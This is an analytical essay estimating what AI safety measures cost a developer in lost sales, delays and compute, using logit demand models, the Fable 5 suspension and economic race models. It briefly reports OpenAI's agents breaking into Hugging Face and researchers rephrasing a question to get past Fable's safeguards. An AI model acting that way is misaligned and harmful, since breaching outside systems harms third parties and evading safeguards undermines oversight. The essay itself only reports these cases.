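A product's weight is usually w = e^(aq − bp), where q is its quality, p is its price, and a and b measure how much customers care about quality and price. Customers can also buy nothing, and analysts usually give that option a weight of 1.

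Customers in the invented company's market could spend $450m a day. Suppose the weights are 4 for the company's new model, 3 for its old one, 3 and 2 for two rivals' models, and 1 for not buying. The new model replaces the old one, so the weights total 9 before the launch and 10 after it.

| Option | Weight | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 3, then 4 | 33.3%, $150m a day | 40%, $180m a day | +$30m |
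| Rival A | 3 | 33.3%, $150m | 30%, $135m | −$15m |
| Rival B | 2 | 22.2%, $100m | 20%, $90m | −$10m |
| Not buying | 1 | 11.1%, $50m | 10%, $45m | −$5m |

Of the $30m a day, $25m is revenue taken from the two rivals, an effect economists call business stealing. The other $5m comes from people who would otherwise have kept their money.

The company can work out the weights of products already on sale from their market shares. If 33.3% of the possible spending goes to its old model and 11.1% goes unspent, the old model's weight is three times that of not buying. The company has to forecast a new model's weight from earlier launches, and this forecast is the least certain number in the calculation.

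The estimate also depends on the size of the market, which nobody can observe because it includes money customers could have spent but didn't. Suppose customers could spend $900m a day instead of $450m, while actual sales stay the same. If the new model's weight is still a third higher than the old one's, the gain from launching it rises from $30m to about $39m a day. The part that comes from rivals falls from $25m to about $13m, because the larger market includes many more people who haven't bought anything.

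### A weaker model

The same formula can estimate the revenue lost to a lower test score. Suppose that without the safety measure, the new model would score four points higher than the old one on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that this improvement raises the weight from 3 to 4. Each point then multiplies the weight by about 1.075. If the safety measure lowers the score by half a point, the new model's weight falls from 4 to about 3.86 and its sales fall from $180m to about $176m a day. Over 90 days on the market, the company loses about $350m in sales.

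This loss is larger than the cost of the 8-day delay because it lasts as long as the model is on sale. It is also close to the $360m cost of a 12-day delay, which is how long half a point of progress takes at 15 points a year. The two results agree only because a four-point improvement takes about 97 days at that pace, which is close to the 90 days of sales.

If a test finds a loss of half a point, give or take one point, the effect on revenue in this example could be anything from a gain of about $350m to a loss of about $1bn. Customers also have to notice the difference before it can affect sales. Many choose a model by trying it on their own work, where they may not notice a half-point difference on a general index.

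A safety measure can also weaken a product for only some of its users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed some conversations to Opus, a less capable model. The company said at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable, according to Fortune (2026). If the invented company did this with 5% of its sessions, and those sessions earned only what the old model would have earned, it would lose 5% of the $30m, or $1.5m a day. The loss would be larger if the rerouted users were its biggest customers, or if rerouting led them to take the rest of their work elsewhere.

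### Customers who don't switch in proportion

A well-known flaw of the logit model is its assumption that a new product takes customers from every other option in proportion to their existing shares. In the example, each rival loses exactly a tenth of its share, and so does the option of not buying. If the new model's main improvement is in programming, and Rival A sells mostly to programmers while Rival B sells cheap translation, Rival A will probably lose much more than a tenth and Rival B almost nothing.

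Real customers differ in this way. Yeni Şafak reports that in August, open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text traffic on Vercel, a platform for software developers, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Some customers send large amounts of text to cheap models, and others pay a lot for a small amount of difficult work. A logit model fitted to traffic would predict that a new Claude model takes most of its customers from open models, which seems unlikely.

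The flaw is worse when a company keeps its old model on sale beside the new one. Adding the new model's weight without removing the old one's gives the company 7/13 of the market, or 53.8%. Its revenue would rise from $150m to $242m a day just because it offered a second, similar product.

Economists correct this with a nested logit model, which groups similar products together. The group's combined weight is (w₁^(1/λ) + w₂^(1/λ))^λ, where λ runs from 0, for perfect substitutes, to 1, for products no more similar to each other than to those outside the group. With λ at 0.5, weights of 4 and 3 combine to (16 + 9)^0.5 = 5, so the company's share is 5 out of 11 and its revenue is about $205m a day. As λ approaches 0, the combined weight approaches 4 and revenue returns to $180m a day.

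So each day of delay could cost $30m, $55m or $92m, depending on how closely the two models compete. Outsiders usually can't estimate λ, but the developer can, by checking its sales records to see how many buyers of its last new model had been using the previous one.

### The sales window

Multiplying the daily loss by 8 also assumes that the delay shortens the period in which the new model earns extra money. Suppose a rival will launch a better product 90 days after the company's planned launch, after which the new model would sell no better than the old one. The company gets 90 days of extra sales if it launches on time and 82 if it launches 8 days late, so it loses 8 × $30m, or $240m.

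Slow adoption doesn't change this. If customers take two weeks to move to a new model whenever it launches, the delay still removes 8 days of full sales from the end of the window.

The loss is much smaller if the end of the window also moves. A rival might need 90 days to copy the new model's best features, so its launch would also come 8 days later. The same would happen if rivals held their own models back for 8 days. The company would still get 90 days of extra sales, worth $2.7bn, but 8 days later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that delay costs about $6m. If the rival's launch moves by only 4 days, the loss is about $120m.

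The company's own next model can also end the window. If that model arrives on its original date, the company loses $240m once. If the whole sequence of models slips by 8 days, the company loses 8 days of each model's extra sales until it catches up. For four models that each add $30m a day, the loss is $960m.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued in June 2026 that a company earns back a significant part of a leading model's training cost in the few months after its release (quoted in Willison, 2026). After that, he said, better models appear, competition grows and profit margins shrink, so every week of delay uses up time the company needs to cover its costs. Ball was writing while the US government was keeping Fable 5 off the market.

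The length of the window depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI found that a different AI model took the lead about every seven weeks. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, and Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after another 69. Yeni Şafak cites another Epoch AI estimate, that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

| What ends the window | Length | Share removed by an 8-day delay |
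|---|---|---|
| Another developer takes the lead | About 7 weeks | 16% |
| The developer replaces its own model | 69 to 84 days | 10–12% |
| Open models catch up | About 4 months | 7% |

The seven-week figure probably understates the window, because a model can lose the lead and still sell well. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. This supports Ball's claim that sales depend on recent models, but it doesn't show that the company would lose 80% of its revenue without them, because many of their customers would have bought older models instead. At the invented company, all $180m of daily revenue comes from a brand-new model, but only $30m of it depends on that model's launch.

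Ball's argument is strongest for a model that barely pays for itself. Suppose the invented company's new model cost $1bn to train and has a seven-week window. The company spends about a quarter of its revenue on chips for serving customers, so it keeps roughly $22.5m of the extra $30m a day. Over 49 days that comes to $1.1bn, which covers the training cost. If the window shrinks to 41 days, it comes to about $920m, leaving the company about $80m short.

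The company has already spent the $1bn on training by the time a finished model is waiting for launch. Holding the model for 8 days therefore costs $180m in lost profit, whether or not the model ever earns back its training cost. The training cost matters when the company is deciding whether to train the next model and expects similar delays.

### How customers switch

These estimates assume that customers move to a better model as soon as it appears and would move just as readily 8 days later. The best public evidence on this comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one connection. Economist Andrey Fradkin studied its data in *Demand for LLMs* (2025). He found that new models gained users quickly and that their use settled within weeks. Some releases mainly took users from competing models, while others mainly attracted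 new users. Apps also commonly used several models at once.

A delay does less lasting damage when customers use several models, which economists call multihoming. An app that already sends requests to both the invented company and Rival A can move more work to the company on the day its new model comes out. The app can move that work away just as easily, so the company can't count on keeping the customers it wins by launching early.

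*State of AI* (2025), a later study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, suggests that some customers do stay. In 100 trillion tokens of traffic, most users of a given model left within months, but people who adopted a model when it first solved a problem for them tended to remain. About 40% of the early users of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were still using them five months later.

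If a rival solves such a problem during the delay, the loss continues after the launch. The invented company's new model would take $25m a day from rivals. If a tenth of that business goes to a rival during the 8-day delay and stays there for another 90 days, the company loses a further $225m ($2.5m a day), which nearly doubles the estimate. This is the main way that counting only the days of delay can underestimate the cost.

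Many of OpenRouter's customers chose the service because it makes switching easy, so they are unusual. Large companies often have to review a supplier's security and negotiate a contract before switching to a new supplier. Even so, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. Customers who pay by use brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), although some large ones have promised to spend a minimum amount.

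Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through the cloud marketplaces of its competitors Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A customer who buys Claude there may be able to try another model without finding a new supplier.

Averages can be misleading because a few customers are very large. Anthropic's five largest accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, averaging roughly 5% each. A customer with that share would bring the invented company $7.5m a day. If one left for a month because the new model was late, the company would lose $225m, almost as much as the logit model predicts for the whole market. Only a few delays would lose such a customer, so the company should probably ask its largest customers about their plans instead of relying on the formula.

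Losing a customer early loses more revenue when customers' spending is growing. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even counting those who cut their spending or left. A customer who went to a rival a year ago may therefore have taken away nine times as much revenue as it was then providing. That year was exceptional, so 900% is not a sound basis for estimating future losses.

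### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest way to learn what a new model is worth would be to take it off the market and watch what customers do. The US government did something close to this in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version for approved customers with fewer safeguards. On the evening of 12 June it withdrew both models, and it restored access to Fable about 18 days later, on 1 July, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026).

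The government had ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that Amazon researchers had got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question and taken the finding to the White House.

Fable 5 launched 84 days before its successor, so the suspension removed about a fifth of its time as Anthropic's newest general model. If the invented company's new model were suspended for as long, the logit estimate of lost revenue would be 18 × $30m, or $540m, because customers could go back to the old model. The crude method would give $3.2bn.

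Anthropic's public accounts can't show which of these is closer. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, which included nearly all of the suspension, and its adjusted operating margin rose from −13% to 19%. It might have done better still with Fable on sale. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" from such restrictions, but gives no figure for lost sales.

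A before-and-after comparison of Fable's own sales would not help much either. The model had been available for only three days before the suspension, and many customers were still trying it out, so there is no normal level of sales to use as a baseline. The return on 1 July is probably more useful. Suppose Anthropic received 60% of the spending on some platform in late June and 64% in late July. The four-point rise, minus the effect of price changes and rival launches in July, would be an estimate of what Fable added. The comparison should use all spending on Anthropic's models, because many Fable users would have gone back to Opus during the suspension.

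Even a good estimate of this kind would measure something different from the cost of a voluntary delay, because the suspension probably cost more per day. Customers who had started using Fable had to change their software without warning, whereas a launch that comes 8 days late interrupts nobody's work. They may also have worried about another government suspension. Fortune's report mentions that foreign customers might drift toward models made in their own countries. That risk comes from the government's power over American companies, and a quiet delay for testing would not create it.

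Other differences work the opposite way. The order was public, so customers knew why the model had been withdrawn and some may have waited for it, whereas customers have nothing to wait for when a company never announces a launch date. The publicity might even have increased demand. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see Anthropic's warnings about its own models as marketing. An official order to withdraw a model because it is dangerous could also work as marketing, though nobody seems to have measured the effect.

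The order also affected rivals. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions. A developer that privately chose to spend longer on testing would not normally slow its competitors.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. People in the rest of Europe could still use ChatGPT, so researchers could compare Italians with their neighbours. No such comparison is possible for Fable 5, which became unavailable everywhere at once.

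David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky measured the effect of Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), using the activity of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for bypassing internet blocks much more.

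The quick recovery suggests that many people found a way to keep working, either with other tools or by reaching ChatGPT through a foreign connection. The difference matters for revenue, because a programmer who changes tools may be a lost customer, while one who gets around the block still wants the product enough to make the effort. The study measured programmers' work and not OpenAI's sales, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

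The ban is also weak evidence about today's market. Most people then used ChatGPT for free, and there were few close substitutes because Google had not yet opened Bard in the EU. Customers who lose a model now can choose from several similar ones. OpenAI also refunded Italians who had bought a subscription in March and stopped charging for renewals during the ban, a direct cost that a late launch avoids.

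### Customers lost to safety rules

A developer can also lose sales because some customers dislike its safety rules. Anthropic introduced such a rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, keeping everything customers sent to the models, and the replies, for 30 days to detect misuse. Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, using the new models voided those terms for that traffic, and customers could not opt out. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their data for a time.

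Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes an earlier Anthropic report saying that the company's data retention requirement would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". OpenAI announced a zero-retention option for its own models in August. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses found it difficult to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information.

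Anthropic's prospectus discusses the problems that data retention caused for Fable, according to Mowshowitz, but press accounts of it don't give the number of customers or the amount of revenue lost. That is typical of the risk section in a prospectus, where companies list what could go wrong partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A company selling shares also has a reason not to dwell on how much its principles cost. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to sound like a normal company.

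The rule can account for only part of the slowdown in Anthropic's growth, and perhaps a very small part. Revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, when the rule was in force. If the earlier rate had continued, third-quarter revenue would have been about $28.4bn, which is $11.6bn more than the actual $16.8bn. But a growth rate of 145% a quarter was unlikely to last. Mowshowitz lists the rule as one possible cause of the slowdown, along with customers' dislike of several Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra and a possible summer lull.

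Anthropic could make a much better estimate from its own records by comparing businesses that had zero-retention contracts with similar ones that didn't. Suppose spending was growing equally fast in both groups before June, then grew by 30% in the first group and 45% in the second over the following quarter. If the first group had been spending $2bn a quarter, the rule would have cost about 15% of that, or $300m. The estimate would be too high if the first group's growth slowed for some other reason, such as banks tightening their budgets that summer.

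In the logit model, a rule that affects only some customers can still be expensive. Suppose customers who need zero retention make up a fifth of the invented company's market, and a rule like Anthropic's keeps them on the old model. The company loses a fifth of the $30m, or $6m a day. Over the 167 days between Fable 5's launch and the replacement of Anthropic's rule, it loses about $1bn, four times as much as from the 8-day delay. Anthropic's customers could likewise fall back on the latest version of Opus, which was exempt from the rule, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

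On 23 November, Anthropic began to offer an early version of the replacement. Business customers still have to keep the data for 30 days, but they can store it themselves and hold the encryption keys. Software periodically scans the data for signs of attacks and alerts Anthropic, which can't read the data. The company developed the system with more than 100 customers and, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, spent hundreds of hours on it and will not charge for it. If the replacement wins back most of the lost business, the original rule will have cost Anthropic several months of reduced sales plus the expense of building the system, and extending the first months' losses over many years would seriously overestimate that cost. The old and new rules are still different safety measures, because Anthropic can no longer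 look at suspicious conversations itself.

Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7bn to $2.3bn of about $33bn, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. It expects stricter enforcement to reduce this revenue. It keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, then restricts or blocks their access.

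This is roughly an upper limit on what Anthropic would have lost by catching every one of these customers immediately. It is not what safety rules cost the company over those months, since it had already collected the money. The true loss would be smaller, because some of these customers would have followed the rules if warned, and breaking commercial terms may have nothing to do with safety. Blocking a customer also frees chips, which a company short of compute can use to serve someone else.

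Anthropic has publicly lost at least one customer over its limits on how people may use Claude. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models after Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Business Standard reports that the prospectus warned of possible "material revenue losses" from these events, again without giving an amount. The agencies' past spending would give a first estimate of the direct loss, but the label could also discourage companies that sell to the government from using Claude. Other customers may have been more willing to buy from Anthropic because it kept its restrictions, and any extra revenue from them would have to be subtracted from the loss.

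## From gross cost to net cost: rivals, offsetting gains and double counting

The invented company's estimate that a late launch costs $30m a day assumes that its rivals keep selling the same models. In practice rivals release new models too, and the company loses much more if it delays alone than if they also delay.

### When rivals wait too

Suppose all three sellers in the example are about to release new models, each with a logit weight a third higher than that of the seller's current model. The company's and Rival A's weights would each rise from 3 to 4 and Rival B's from 2 to about 2.67, while the weight of not buying would stay at 1. If all three launch, the company sells $154.3m a day, only slightly more than today's $150m, because its rivals have improved as much as it has.

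| Who waits | The company's sales per day | Compared with everyone launching |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $154.3m | |
| The company alone | $126.6m | −$27.7m |
| The company and Rival A | $139.7m | −$14.6m |
| All three | $150.0m | −$4.3m |
| Both rivals, but not the company | $180.0m | +$25.7m |

If the company waits and its two rivals don't, it loses $27.7m a day. The rivals gain $24.1m of that, and customers don't spend the other $3.6m. If all three wait, the company loses only $4.3m a day. If it cited the $27.7m to oppose a law that made all three wait, it would overstate the law's cost to itself more than sixfold.

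But an agreement to wait is hard to keep. If both rivals wait, the company can sell $180m a day by launching, compared with $150m by waiting, and each rival has a similar incentive to launch. The $4.3m figure is therefore right only when something holds all three companies to the delay. A company deciding alone should use $27.7m unless it has good reason to expect the others to wait too.

Society's loss moves in the opposite direction, because customers can buy a rival's new model if only one seller waits, but nobody gets a better model if all three do. That includes the many customers who would have bought a model either way and now pay the same price for an older one.

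Consumer surplus is the value customers get beyond the price they pay. In the logit model, the surplus lost each day is the size of the market multiplied by ln(W₁ ÷ W₀) ÷ b. W₁ is the total weight if everyone launches, W₀ is the total weight in the case being considered, and b is customers' sensitivity to price, with today's price counted as 1. If a 1% price rise would cost the company 2% of its sales, b is 3. Customers then lose $38.9m a day when all three sellers wait and $13.4m when only the company does.

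The sellers' lost profit adds to this. If each seller spends a quarter of its revenue on chips for serving customers, together they lose $8.6m a day when everyone waits and $2.7m when only the company does. The total is $47.5m a day for a shared delay, about three times the $16.1m when the company waits alone. These figures leave out any harm the delay prevents.

### Models of a race

Economists have built several models of how developers respond to one another, using assumed payoffs and risks rather than estimates from sales. The models are therefore more useful for identifying what the cost of safety depends on than for estimating its size.

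In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning the market is its share of total performance. A disaster caused by any of them wipes out the prize and imposes a loss on every developer. Suppose two developers each have a performance of 10. If one moves enough compute to safety to lower its performance to 9, its chance of winning drops from 50% to 47.4%. If both do so, each still has a 50% chance.

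In their model, performance is p = BX^β, where X is the compute spent on performance, and safety is s = AY^α ÷ p^θ, where Y is the compute spent on safety. A, B, α and β describe how productive the compute is. The exponent θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and the researchers treat a high θ as a large safety tax. θ can be close to zero or negative when only safe products sell well.

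Their main result is that, among identical developers, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α ÷ β. This is because doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, doubling compute reduces safety by 29%, so cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling compute raises safety by 19%.

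Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes a safe outcome almost certain, because that developer can win the race while being careful. A small subsidy can do harm. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, explains that safety can be especially low when one developer is slightly ahead, because those behind may sacrifice safety for performance to catch up. The same measure is therefore less of a burden for a developer with a long lead. Redwood Research similarly considers a developer that takes the risks seriously but has a competitor close behind. It concludes that making this developer more powerful will lead it to spend more on safety if extra capability brings diminishing returns.

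*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and making it safe. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (quoted in Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). A developer can therefore wish that nobody were racing and still be worse off if it slows down alone.

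The models differ on whether rivals would follow a developer that slows down. According to the Harris School, a firm that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In the invented market, if Rival A also waited, the company's cost of waiting would fall from $27.7m to $14.6m a day.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms would slow or pause development without an agreement. Each firm can change its speed at any time, anywhere between a complete pause and a maximum. Safety improves at a steady rate that neither firm controls. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk does not fall as the gap widens. Development costs nothing, so a pause saves no money.

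A firm's profit in this model is e^(αA₁ − βA₂), where A₁ is its own capability, A₂ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. (These are different from the α and β in Jensen and colleagues' model.) If α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and each firm could advance by one unit, a firm that pauses while its rival advances earns 39% less than if both had advanced. If both pause, each earns 9.5% less. As in the invented market, most of the loss from pausing alone comes from the rival's progress.

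Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans: racing at full speed forever, and pacing, in which the leading firm stops when it is some distance ahead of safety and waits until either safety or its rival catches up. Pacing cannot last when the danger is low, because each firm gains by racing, and racing cannot last when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger either plan can last, so the cost of restraint depends partly on what each firm expects the other to do.

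They also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder. If a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A developer that can't observe its rivals' internal progress has to allow for a hidden lead when it estimates what a pause will cost.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for the gap between unilateral and shared restraint. The model has three competing developers and covers a "takeoff period" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a rule that binds all three, a developer will accept one more month of delay if it reduces the cumulative danger of a catastrophe by at least 0.25%. That threshold reflects only the cost of receiving the profits a month later.

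A developer acting alone requires a reduction of 8.3%. It counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which raises the requirement from 0.25% to 0.75%. The other 7.5 points come from business stealing. In the model, arriving a month earlier multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, and the prize for winning is half of the industry's value.

The 8.3% comes from a calibrated model rather than a measurement. Gan chose the benefit of arriving early so that competing developers would put half of their compute into capability research, and business stealing has to be large to explain why they would go that fast. The claim that business stealing dominates also depends on the order in which the changes are made. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if done first, but only 39% if developers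 already count all of the danger they cause.

Gan is less hopeful than the Harris School about rivals following a cautious developer. If one developer adopts the slow pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. If it slows by a smaller amount, its rivals also slow down when the prize is more than three times what each developer would keep without winning it, and speed up when the prize is less than that.

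A shared rule must also cover the specific cost being estimated. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed. All six would pay for audits, but a developer that delayed a launch for safety would still bear the resulting loss alone.

### Taking the compute from customers or from research

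A developer that moves chips to safety work has to choose which other work to take them from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two options during the 18-month takeoff period, taking the chips from capability research or from serving customers. The model starts with a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers, the same split as the invented company's.

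Gan measures the cost of both sources by the services that customers lose. The value of those services is the square root of the product of model quality and the compute that serves customers, so the marginal chip serving customers is worth half as much as the average one. Cutting customers' share of the compute from 45% to 35.23% raises the safety share from 5% to 14.77% and reduces the value of the period's services by 1 − √(35.23 ÷ 45), or 11.5%.

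From that point, Gan calculates the cost of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety. If that compute comes from customers, they get less service now, but every new model arrives on schedule. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their service, but the takeoff period ends 0.11 months (about three days) later. Customers then wait longer for better models and for any chips they could use once the research is finished.

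The delay also gives safety researchers more time to learn before each more dangerous model arrives. In Gan's calculation, a point taken from research removes 25% more danger than a point taken from customers, so it is the cheaper way to reduce danger even if it costs up to 25% more.

| Source of one more point of compute | Services customers lose | Services lost for the same reduction in danger |
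|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.26% | 1.26% |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 2.11% | 1.69% |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of them | 1.18% | 0.95% |

Whether it is cheaper to take chips from customers or from capability research depends on what happens to the research chips at the end of the period. If customers can then use 95% of all compute, delaying the research is expensive, so taking chips from customers now is cheaper. If customers' share stays at 45%, taking them from capability research is cheaper. The two sources cost the same when customers can use 63.5%.

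That threshold depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the developer gives up three times as much customer service for safety, the threshold rises above 100%, and capability research is the cheaper source of compute whatever happens to the freed chips. If the value of additional service falls off more slowly as customers get more compute, with an exponent of 0.75 instead of the square root's 0.5, the threshold drops to 42.9%, and customers are the cheaper source even if they can't use any of the freed chips.

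The answer also depends on the share of compute the developer already uses for research. Above about 64%, research is the better source of safety compute in every case, because cutting a large budget by one percentage point causes less delay than cutting a small one. Gan estimates Anthropic's share from its prospectus. Paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and then at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Based on the 2026 figure, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research.

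This reading of the accounts is plausible but uncertain. If the remainder was exactly 73%, and free users and ordinary internal work took more than 9 percentage points of it, Anthropic's research share would be below 64%. Some of the spending is also already safety work, and Gan holds the shares constant although Anthropic's moved by 11 points within about a year.

Gan draws another inference from the prospectus that helps in pricing compute. Anthropic stated that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, yet it kept most of that compute from paying customers. This suggests that it values an hour of research on a chip more than the revenue that hour would bring in, so using the revenue as the cost of taking the chip from research would understate that cost.

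The model also relies on unmeasured risk figures. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the probability of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Replacing the 75% with 25%, and lowering the 40% to match, leaves the threshold at 63.5%. But Gan also uses these figures to estimate how productive safety research is, assuming a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If research is a tenth as productive, the threshold falls to 38.2% and customers become the cheaper source in every case.

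Gan measures services on an index, not in dollars, and accounts for rivals only by capping any delay at 12 months. The results can guide the choice between two sources of compute, but they can't give the invented company's total in dollars.

### Gains to subtract

The costs estimated for the invented company so far are gross, and the measure's gains still have to come off them.

Avoided incidents are the clearest saving. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A similar incident, with a two-week halt and an investigation like OpenAI's, could cost the invented company about $356m: $58m for idle chips, $291m in profit from a launch 14 days late, and $7m for the investigation. If the monitor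 lowers the chance of such an incident in a year from 25% to 10%, the expected saving is 15% of $356m, or $53m.

The cost of the incident is easier to estimate than the change in its probability. A company with one serious incident in its history can't tell from that alone whether the yearly chance was 5% or 50%. Its records of near misses would help, because it could check how many the monitor would have caught early. The saving also covers only what the company would lose, not the damage to a firm in Hugging Face's position.

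Safety can also attract customers. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. The evidence for AI models is weaker and mixed. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the company expected users to care whether a model stays within its authority, but some of Anthropic's business customers found its data retention rule hard to accept.

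A company could test whether a monitor raises sales by comparing how often it wins contracts before and after introducing the monitor, both from buyers who ask about monitoring and from buyers who don't. Suppose the comparison shows that the monitor raises the invented company's sales by 0.2%, or $110m a year. After the cost of serving the extra customers, the gain is $82m a year. It would be smaller if the company had no spare chips, because it would have to turn away other customers to serve the new ones.

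Some safety work improves the product directly. Bai and colleagues found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness raised the test scores of their larger models. Safety research may also produce methods that make models more capable. Gan considers cases in which each unit of compute spent on safety advances capability as much as 0.2 units spent on capability research. At that rate, $100m of safety research would advance capability as much as $20m of capability research, so its net cost would be $80m. The 0.2 is assumed, but in Gan's model a regulator choosing an allocation gains more from learning whether safety work also advances capability than from learning how productive that work is.

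The invented company measured the half-point loss by comparing the model with and without the safety measure, so that figure already includes any product improvement that shows up on the tests. Subtracting the improvement from the cost separately would count it twice.

### Counting each loss once

Costs are as easy to count twice as gains, because delay, compute, test scores and sales are often different measurements of the same loss.

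Idle chips are one example of double counting. The halted training is valuable partly because it leads to a model the company can sell. If the company values the idle chips at the sales the late model would have made, and then adds the sales lost to the delay, it counts those sales twice. Valuing the chips at their rent avoids this. The rent is a separate loss because the chips start their next job late.

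The company should also leave out chips that moved to other work. The Next Web reports that in the week after 7 August, when OpenAI moved Astra to more secure systems, compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Compute allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysis and that the total fell by only about 2%. Treating the whole Astra reduction as idle compute would make the idle part look more than six times as large as it was. But OpenAI's figures cover only where the chips went, and the replacement work may have been less valuable.

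The invented company can express its half-point loss in test score as 12 days of progress or as lost sales, but adding both would count the same loss twice. The lower score also can't reduce sales before the model launches, so with a 90-day sales window and an 8-day delay, it affects sales for only 82 days.

When a company loses a sale, it also avoids the compute cost of serving that customer, which is about a quarter of the revenue. A total that includes compute costs should therefore count only three quarters of lost sales.

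The monitor's cost depends on whether the company can rent more chips. If it can, the monitor costs $1.5bn a year. If it can't, it might take the 5% of its compute that the monitor needs from customers, whose share would fall from 45% to 40%. By Gan's square-root formula, customers would lose 5.7% of the value of the service, and if sales fell in proportion, the company would lose $3.1bn a year. That figure replaces the $1.5bn, since the company would be running the monitor on chips it already pays for.

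Redwood Research's speed unit avoids some of these problems, but a company that reports a 20% slowdown of all its work would count the same loss twice if it also added the value of the work left undone.

### The total for the invented company

The table compares the sum of the company's separate estimates with a total that counts each loss once and subtracts the gains. Both totals cover the first year and assume the company can rent the chips for its monitor.

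| Item | Adding every estimate | Counting each loss once |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | $1,500m | $1,500m |
| Chips idle during the halt | $115m | $33m |
| 8-day launch delay | $240m | $166m |
| Lower score, as lost sales | $350m | $223m |
| Lower score again, as 12 days of progress | $360m | |
| Incidents avoided | | −$53m |
| Customers who value safety | | −$82m |
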